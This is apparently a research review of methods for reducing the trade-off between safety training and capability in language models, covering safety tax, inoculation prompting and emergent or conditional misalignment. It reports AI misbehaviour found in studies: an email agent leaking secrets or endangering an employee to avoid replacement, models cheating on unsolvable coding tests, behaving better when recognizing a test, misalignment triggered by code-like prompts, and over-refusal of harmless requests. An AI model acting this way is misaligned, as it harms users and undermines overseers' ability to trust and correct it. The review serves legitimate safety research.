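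The restriction to low-rank updates is another possible cause of the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Plaut used LoRA because training all the weights needed more memory than he had. The rank of LoRA's added matrices limits how complicated a change they can make. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 allows about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. If this limit were the cause, a higher rank should have weakened the trade-off. Plaut repeated the experiment at rank 64, with four times as many trainable numbers, and the line fitted almost as well as before (R² = 0.75). He also cites earlier work that found rank 64 nearly indistinguishable from training all the weights. Low rank is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though only training every weight on the same pairs could rule it out.

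## Trade-offs that shrink when data or method changes

One way to test whether a trade-off comes from a training method is to change the method. If a new method gives a model of the same size a combination of capability and safety that the old method did not, then the limit came from the old method. For example, the downward line in Plaut's ToolEmu results would no longer look like a limit of small models if another method put one of the same models well above it.

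A fair comparison starts both methods from the same weights and evaluates them on the same tests. To show that the trade-off has shrunk, the new method has to do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. If the old method scores 60 for capability and 90 for safety, a new method that scores 70 and 80 may only have stopped at another point on the same trade-off curve. A new method that scores 70 and 90 has moved the curve.

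If new training examples alone produce the combination of capability and safety, that combination is reachable within the data-and-objectives family. Freezing some weights or altering the gradient changes the optimizer, so success with such a method shows only that the combination is reachable in the wider gradient-based family.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

A large reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Safety training can damage this skill. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the damage, known as the safety tax, by comparing reasoning performance J before and after safety training, where θ₀ stands for the weights before and θ for the weights after:

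safety tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

The tax is therefore a property of a particular training run, and two methods can impose very different taxes on the same model.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In two separate runs, each with a different dataset, the team trained all of the model's weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. DirectRefusal gives every question the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The team then tested the model on mathematics and science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

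| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training.

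Their other results make the trade-off look less fixed. A second reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on the science test GPQA after training on SafeChain, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This is a failure of the training rather than a trade-off, because LIMO-32B lost capability without becoming safer. Huang and colleagues guessed that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the safety data, so the examples resembled what it would have written.

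### Safety data in the model's own words

A team that included Huang tested this guess a year later. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had the model rewrite its safety data before training on it:

1. Give the model the reasoning from an existing safety example and ask it to express that reasoning in its own words.
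2. Do the same with the final answer.
3. Discard any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or comments on the instructions instead of carrying them out, and keep the original text in its place.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting examples in the usual way.

Rewriting makes the examples more probable under the model's existing weights, so learning them should change those weights less. The experiments used s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal and two other safety datasets, R1-ACT and STAR-1, whose examples include some reasoning about whether a request is harmful.

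| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison because the model, the questions and the safety score were the same. Rewriting the examples doubled reasoning accuracy, so more than half of the original loss in accuracy came from their wording. The improvement was larger with DirectRefusal, but the model also became somewhat easier to jailbreak.

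In a further experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The numbers are noisy, since a separate experiment with what appears to be the same 600 original examples gave 16.4%, but a 37-point increase is too large to dismiss.

The reason rewriting works is less certain. Xie and colleagues point out that the models that kept their reasoning also answered mathematics problems in a way that resembled the original model. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that has stopped reasoning will give different answers whatever made it stop. Rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single stock thought with a thousand different ones, and the variety may help as much as the familiar style.

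One of the team's runs caused no measurable loss of reasoning ability on average. They trained s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA. The model scored 59.2% on reasoning, compared with 57.8% before safety training, and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. The same procedure with the original data left the safety score unchanged, so the model evidently learned almost nothing in that run, and comparing the two runs can't show how much the rewriting contributed. But the successful run still shows that a 7-billion-weight model can combine this level of reasoning with this level of refusal, which the 2025 results had made look impossible.

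### Changing which weights move

Other methods keep the safety data but restrict how training uses it. Earlier work had found that the attention heads most involved in different values overlap. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for heads where safety and general ability interfere least, scoring each head in two ways before any safety training.

The first score uses gradients. Let g_safe be the gradient of a safety loss for the head's weights and g_gen the gradient of a general-ability loss. The conflict between them is

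O = (1 − cos(g_safe, g_gen)) / 2

which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. The second score comes from switching the head off and recording how much general accuracy and refusals change. Cai and colleagues ranked the heads on both effects, from 0 to 1, and combined the ranks as S = exp(general rank − safety rank). The final score is O × S.

For example, a head whose gradients are 120 degrees apart has O = 0.75. If its ranks are 0.9 for general ability and 0.3 for safety, S is about 1.82 and the final score is about 1.37. If the gradients are instead 60 degrees apart and the two ranks are swapped, the final score is about 0.14. The method trains the quarter of heads with the lowest scores and freezes the rest.

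The team tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests. They trained only the weights that form each attention head's queries, which determine what the head looks for in the text. Each pair of numbers in the table shows average general performance, then average safety.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
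| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

On Llama, training only the low-conflict heads produced more safety and preserved more ability than training all the heads, so the usual method lost more ability than its safety gain required. Most of the improvement came from training fewer heads, though. Training a random quarter of them recovered 21 of the 29 points that full training lost, and choosing the low-conflict heads recovered another 3.5. On Qwen and Mistral, training the low-conflict heads preserved more ability than full training but produced less safety, which could be a move along the same trade-off curve. On Qwen, it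 did beat training a random quarter on both measures.

Part of the loss from full training also came from a change in how the model answered. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, much further than its score on the knowledge exam MMLU. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the fully trained model skipped the working and wrote only a wrong answer, 66 instead of 81, while the model with low-conflict training still worked through the steps. A model that has stopped writing out its working may still be able to do the mathematics.

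### Removing part of each safety update

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can change the direction in which all of them move. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove the part of each safety gradient that would affect general performance. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a few hundred examples of general abilities, such as helpful answers and truthful answers, and calculate the gradient of the loss for each ability.
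2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1.
3. For every safety gradient g, subtract the part that lies along these directions, so that the update uses g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂ and so on.
4. Recalculate the general directions every few steps, because they change as the weights move.

Suppose there are two weights, the general loss changes only along the direction (1, 0), and the safety gradient is (3, 4). The method removes the first component of the gradient and leaves (0, 4). A step with a small learning rate η leaves the general loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by about 16η. An ordinary step would lower it by about 25η, so protecting the general loss slows safety training but does not stop it.

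The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the general losses that the developer chose. Larger steps can still do damage through curvature, an effect that Springer and colleagues described for fine-tuning. Recalculating the directions during training matters for the same reason. When the team kept the first set throughout, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was no better than with no protection.

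Sun and colleagues report that their method raised the average gain over the original model from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama 3.1 8B, when supervised fine-tuning and DPO followed one another. These averages combine the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a small change counts for a lot where the original score was low. SimpleQA, on which the original Qwen model scored 3.33%, accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole improvement. The team itself advises reading the separate scores, which are more informative:

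| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Knowledge exam (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The loss in instruction following disappeared almost completely at about the same level of safety. The small loss in science remained, and the loss on MMLU grew slightly. This fits the method, because the protected examples concerned helpfulness and truthfulness. In a separate test, protecting only truthful answers restored the SimpleQA score, while protecting only helpful answers improved it little. A developer using this method has to know in advance which abilities to protect.

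### Showing an agent when to continue and when to stop

For an agent that operates a computer, refusing is only one of several safe responses. If a fake login page appears during a harmless task, the best response is usually to leave the page and finish the task. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, a study from September 2026, built training data that separates these cases. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which sees only screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard, on three kinds of recorded attempts:

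- 2,199 successful attempts at ordinary tasks.
- 460 risk-handling attempts, in which the task contains a hazard such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up, and the agent avoids it and completes the task.
- 81 refusals, for harmful requests or tasks with no safe way to finish.

They then compared mixtures of these examples over the same number of training steps. OSWorld measures how often an agent completes ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND gives agents harmless-looking instructions in situations where following them can cause harm, and attack avoidance is the percentage of cases in which that harm doesn't occur.

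| Training data | OSWorld success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and risk handling | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three | 49.72% | 66.30% |

Training for capability alone left the agent almost as unsafe as before. The full training mixture raised attack avoidance tenfold without lowering task success, so the unsafe result came from the choice of examples, not the model's size or the training method. Refusals made up 3% of the full mixture, but removing them cut attack avoidance from 66.30% to 13.00%.

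The mixtures also show how a developer could create a trade-off by accident. Someone who had tried only ordinary tasks and refusals would have seen task success fall from 48.48% to 43.21% as the share of refusals grew, and might have concluded that making an agent safer makes it less capable. Replacing the extra refusals with risk-handling examples raised task success by 6.5 points and left avoidance almost unchanged. A small trade-off may remain, because the agent that learned risk handling but no refusals completed more tasks (53.19%) than the one trained on all three. But reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised the latter agent's task success to 54.17%, while its avoidance fell only to 64.30%.

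Kang and colleagues caution that attack avoidance does not distinguish an agent that continued safely from one that refused or failed at the task. Their results suggest that much of the score comes from stopping. Risk-handling examples, which demonstrate safe continuation, raised avoidance by only 6 points on their own, whereas refusal examples raised it by 61. The agent still completed about half of the ordinary tasks, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

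### Training on safety before fine-tuning

All of these methods add safety to a model that already has its abilities. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model continues to predict text, but developers choose the documents more carefully. Safety training at this stage could change which solution later fine-tuning selects.

In *Safety Mid-Training* (October 2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues taught a model safety and general reasoning in the same format. For each of about 185,000 prompts, the model first wrote a document with fixed headings: the task, the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond and how to check the facts. For a mathematics problem, the document gives a solution strategy as the best way to respond. For a request aimed at stealing a password, it records the harm to privacy and suggests helping with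 legitimate account recovery instead. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer, guided by a reference answer. A larger model rejected poor results, and the original model trained on the rest.

The table gives the average success rate of harmful prompts and average performance on general benchmarks, excluding benchmarks that shared a source with the training data.

| Model | Successful attacks, before → after | General performance, before → after |
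|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8 → 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 |

These gains overstate how much safety and capability help each other. The starting models had only been through pretraining, which often leaves models unable to answer in the form a test expects, so some of the gain in general performance probably came from learning to answer questions at all. Half of the method also consists of training on general tasks. The results after further training are a better test. When all the models went through the same fine-tuning, those with safety midtraining remained safer than the others without losing general ability. They also kept most of their safety after later training with no safety data, the kind of training that weakened Qwen3-1.7B's refusals in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

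*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, shows more directly that earlier documents can determine what fine-tuning selects. The team trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about a model spec, a text that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Each copy had a different spec. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one based them on valuing affordability and the other on liking American culture. The team then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences.

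The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations fit both values equally well, just as the training questions in the unicorn experiment fit two grammatical rules. In both experiments, other text determined how the model generalized. No one could have predicted the difference from the fine-tuning data alone.

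The team also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained why a model should not protect itself at others' expense, and the fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included reasoning about the spec, without the earlier documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

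For Qwen3-32B, this advantage disappeared with enough fine-tuning. The team increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the upper end of that range both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Good behaviour on these tests was therefore reachable without the documents, which mainly reduced the number of examples needed to select it. The tests do not measure general ability, so we can't tell from these rates alone whether the method carries a safety tax.

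### Whether good behaviour spreads

A 2026 OpenAI experiment suggests that developers may not have to train every kind of good behaviour separately. If they did, even a small trade-off for each could add up to a large one. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with realistic conversations that tested fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A grader rewarded each answer according to criteria written for that conversation. The researchers trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

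The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. General ability did not decline. The model's score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

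In another run, the team used only conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests gives a model programming problems that it cannot solve honestly and checks whether it cheats. The score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

A control run shows that the reward made the difference, as the selection explanation predicts. With the original reward, scores improved significantly on seven of the ten tests the team checked. When the team kept the same network and the 5% of new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, scores improved significantly on none of them.

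The good behaviour was also harder to undo. Instructions to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests by 0.25 and the new model's by only 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new model also worsened less after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but this comparison was with a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

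The model became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, since the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both models had answered. But it refused about one more in every 80 everyday requests, a drawback for users that tests of science and programming do not detect.

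### How much of the tax remains

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes some loss of general performance as inevitable when developers fine-tune a model for safety, and notes that methods for reducing the loss still left a slight drawback. A small loss that remained under every method would be some evidence for a real limit, but so far the remaining losses vary too much to look like one. Rewritten data left a loss of about 9 points on s1.1-7B with full training and none on average with QLoRA, and the computer-use agent and OpenAI's model ended up more capable than the models they started from or were compared with.

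A tax can exist even when benchmarks don't detect one. GPQA's hardest set has 198 questions, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of almost 7 points in either direction. Measuring the difference between two such scores to within 1 point would take about 18,000 questions for each model, or fewer if the models tended to miss the same ones. An average can also obscure losses on individual benchmarks. The QLoRA model improved on two reasoning benchmarks but scored about half a point lower on the other two. And nobody can test every ability that safety training might damage.

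These comparisons often measure safety more narrowly than capability. Many of the safety scores record whether a model refuses requests from a fixed list, which very little training can change. Xie and colleagues raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3% with ten DirectRefusal examples. Models trained on DirectRefusal also refused about half of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the original model refused none of them. Those figures appear to come from models trained on the original data, so it is uncertain whether rewriting the examples reduces these unnecessary refusals.

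Refusal tests can also give different results for the same model. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 98.4% of the prompts on three benchmarks but harmful answers to 40% of the questions on a fourth, BeaverTails, and rewriting the data changed neither figure. Some of the difference may come from how each benchmark defines harm. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for a Spanish swear word. A method that removes the tax under one benchmark's standard may not remove it under another's.

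A model can also score well without having learned the intended behaviour, for example by recognizing a test and behaving better there than with real users. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this problem with 16 tests based on real user traffic. Their model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points instead of 9.1. These tests may have left less room for improvement, but the smaller gain is probably closer to what users would notice.

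## Attempts to train a narrow behaviour without broad misalignment

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding good behaviour in conversations about health improved a model's behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests. The code had security holes that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The team called this emergent misalignment.

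They measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

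Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as teaching a course on security. Like models trained on secure code, these models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so insecure code alone did not explain the effect. The team suggested that a legitimate request gives the assistant a reason to write insecure code without bad intentions.

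The goal of this research is a model that learns the narrow task as well as it would with ordinary fine-tuning, and behaves like the original model everywhere else. Writing insecure code is a convenient stand-in for training that is useful in one setting but harmful if its effects spread to others, though hardly anyone wants an assistant that does it. A developer might, for example, want to train a model on documents about cheating so that it can help catch cheats.

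Training appears to find broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which general misalignment took a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain, and was more stable. This resembles the preference for simple solutions in the grammar experiments.

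### Three ways to keep a behaviour narrow

One approach is to penalize the model for departing from its original answers. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the current ones, the loss becomes

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuning data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the next token y after a given text, it is

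D_KL(θ, θ₀) = Σ_y p_θ(y) log( p_θ(y) / p_θ₀(y) )

The divergence is zero when the new model gives every token the same probability as the original does, and large when it gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the original.

Suppose there are only two ways to finish a program, and the original model produces the insecure one 1% of the time. Every fine-tuning example uses the insecure one. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the new model produces it more than 99% of the time, but with λ = 1 it is lowest at about 28%. A strong penalty can therefore stop a model from learning the task if the developer calculates the penalty on the task's own examples. Calculating it on other text avoids this, because the penalty then applies only to changes outside the task.

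A developer can also mix benign data, such as ordinary questions with helpful answers, into the fine-tuning set. A broadly misaligned model has a higher loss on these examples, while a model that misbehaves only on the narrow task can fit both kinds of data.

Inoculation prompting instead changes the prompts, starting every fine-tuning example with an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. The instruction already makes bad answers more probable, so the model needs to change less to fit them. The model can also learn to give bad answers only when the instruction is present.

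### What each method costs

Kaczér's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples in each set. They also tried preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards, much like an inoculation prompt without words. Averaging their scores over the four datasets gives the following percentages:

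| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the narrow task | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| 5% random benign data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
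| 5% selected benign data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Narrow behaviour without broad misalignment would appear as a low number in the first column and about 36 in the second. The KL penalty nearly eliminated general misalignment but also roughly halved what the model learned of the narrow task. Benign data did not reduce learning of the narrow task in this way.

To select the most useful benign examples, the team compared the loss of the aligned model with the average loss of several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets:

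score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

An example with an aligned loss of 1.0 and a misaligned loss of 1.6 scores about 0.6, since ε is a small constant that keeps very low aligned losses from inflating the score. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which the team left out because they made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

Strengthening the KL penalty reduces general misalignment but also lowers the score on the narrow task. On medical advice, a penalty weight of 0.03 gave 10.3% general misalignment and 52.5% on the narrow task. A weight of 0.1 gave 1.6% and 35.8%, and a weight of 0.3 gave 0% and 6.6%. Adding 5% selected benign data gave 1.5% and 52.4%, which is about the same general misalignment as a weight of 0.1 but a much higher score on the narrow task. The penalty therefore caused part of the conflict between the narrow task and general alignment.

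The penalty also prevented some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to solve 30–38% of these problems, but with the KL penalty it solved at most 1%, no more than before training. The original model's answers are wrong on this task, so a penalty for departing from them directly discourages the model from learning it. On questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm and may have helped slightly.

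Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with steering left it at 66% or 38%, depending on the steering strength. Inoculation prompting did not interfere with learning in this setting. It also worked better on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where it lowered average general misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%. But misalignment on the narrow task also fell, from 44.4% to 31.7%, which is expected if the model had partly associated the bad advice with the instruction, which was missing at evaluation. These comparisons come mostly from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

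An earlier comparison ranked the methods differently. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods while training Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice. They used only about 300 examples of good behaviour to protect the rest of the model's behaviour. All the methods showed a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. Mixing in the good examples did not prevent general misalignment, and giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the task. A KL penalty gave the best results, ahead of more elaborate methods such as gradient projection.

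The two teams applied the KL penalty to different text, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Azarbal's team calculated it on the examples of good behaviour, where it does not conflict with the narrow task, and Kaczér's team calculated it on the bad advice. Azarbal's team also counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér's threshold was 30, so a mildly worse answer would count against mixing only in Azarbal's study. The teams used a similar number of benign examples (5% of 5,400 is 270), but the content differed. Azarbal's team also found that a more varied set of safety examples worked better than its first set.

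In another experiment, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. To prevent this, they added examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake. The model stopped agreeing with mistakes about common divisors only when the corrections were also about common divisors.

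### Misalignment that returns with a cue

The low rates in these comparisons come from questions that look nothing like the fine-tuning data. Dubiński and colleagues also tested prompts that resemble it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions both on their own and with a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

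When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time to the plain questions but 25.0% of the time with the template. For GPT-4.1 the rates were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. The original GPT-4o gave none in either case. The team calls this conditional misalignment because it appears only when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. The misaligned answers cover the same wide range of topics as in ordinary emergent misalignment, so the model is not just writing insecure code again.

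Raising the share of benign data in GPT-4o's training mixture from 10% to 80% lowered its rate of misaligned answers with the template only slightly, from 25.0% to 22.3%. Some misaligned answers remained even when insecure code made up just 5% of the mixture.

A similar split appeared when the harmful and benign examples had the same form. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained fish, and every fish recipe also included a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Its score on a truthfulness test did not fall, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

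Adding the benign data afterwards worked better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, about ten times as often as without it. These few misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. However, the later conversations may also have weakened the narrow behaviour, which the eight questions do not measure.

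Models trained with inoculation prompting could still become misaligned when given certain other prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction behaved well without a system prompt but became misaligned under some harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that prompt, most of the models seldom or never said they were Hitler, but with it they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some of the inoculated models said they were Hitler even when instructed never to adopt unexpected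 characters.

Training methods closer to those companies use reduced these effects but did not remove them. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that requested them. When the prompt was restored after training, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning that led to each wrong answer. Such reasoning usually includes the fact that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may work as a longer and clearer inoculation prompt.

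The difference matters because, as Dubiński and colleagues report, Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude. Anthropic's researchers found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where a model reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. They also found that ordinary safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

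### Two rules that fit the same data

A training set that mixes insecure code with ordinary conversation is consistent with more than one rule for when a model misbehaves. The table compares three such rules.

| Prompt | In the training data? | Misbehave always | Misbehave when the prompt looks like code | Misbehave only on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | Yes | Bad | Bad | Bad |
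| Ordinary question | Yes | Bad | Good | Good |
| Ordinary question in a code template | No | Bad | Bad | Good |

The benign conversations rule out always misbehaving, because they show good answers to ordinary questions. They leave open both the target rule, misbehaving only on coding tasks, and the rule of misbehaving whenever a prompt looks like code. These two rules fit every training example equally well and differ only on ordinary questions in a code template, so plain test questions can't distinguish them either. Real models follow these rules only loosely, since even with the template GPT-4o gave acceptable answers three times out of four.

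The same problem arose with the unicorn sentences, where two grammatical rules fit all the training questions. This problem also explains why adding more benign data made so little difference to GPT-4o. None of the added conversations used a code template, so a model that had learned to misbehave when it saw the template incurred no extra loss on them. A near-zero score on the plain questions therefore doesn't show that training reached the target combination.

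### Adding the missing examples

If this explanation is right, training should favour the target once the data contain good answers in the suspicious context. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with bad security, legal and medical advice. The paper distinguishes the situation a user describes from the request the user makes. In the bad-advice data, every prompt on computer security comes with a bad answer, so the model can learn to misbehave whenever computer security is mentioned, whatever the request.

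Their method needs no knowledge of which examples are harmful:

1. Take the opening sentences of prompts in the fine-tuning set, stopping before the first request, and keep those of 6 to 60 words.
2. Add benign examples equal to 10% of the fine-tuning set.
3. Add a copy of each benign example with one of the saved openings attached to the question, and leave the good answer unchanged.

In one copy, a user worries about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a film character. The assistant answers the question as it did before.

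To test for conditional misalignment, the team put a sentence about the user's situation before each of the eight questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds. Every row except the first adds the same number of examples.

| Added data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Generic safety data | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
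| Half generic, half exact copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half generic, half copies with everyday situations | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half generic, half copies with situations from the fine-tuning set | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The models still learned the narrow task. With the last mixture, they gave bad advice on 92.9%, 93.9% and 98.6% of held-out requests in the three domains, almost the same as without added data. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which is partly why they are much higher than those of Kaczér and colleagues. On four harmless tasks, including the Faroese questions and the swapped arithmetic symbols, the method scored at most 1.3 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

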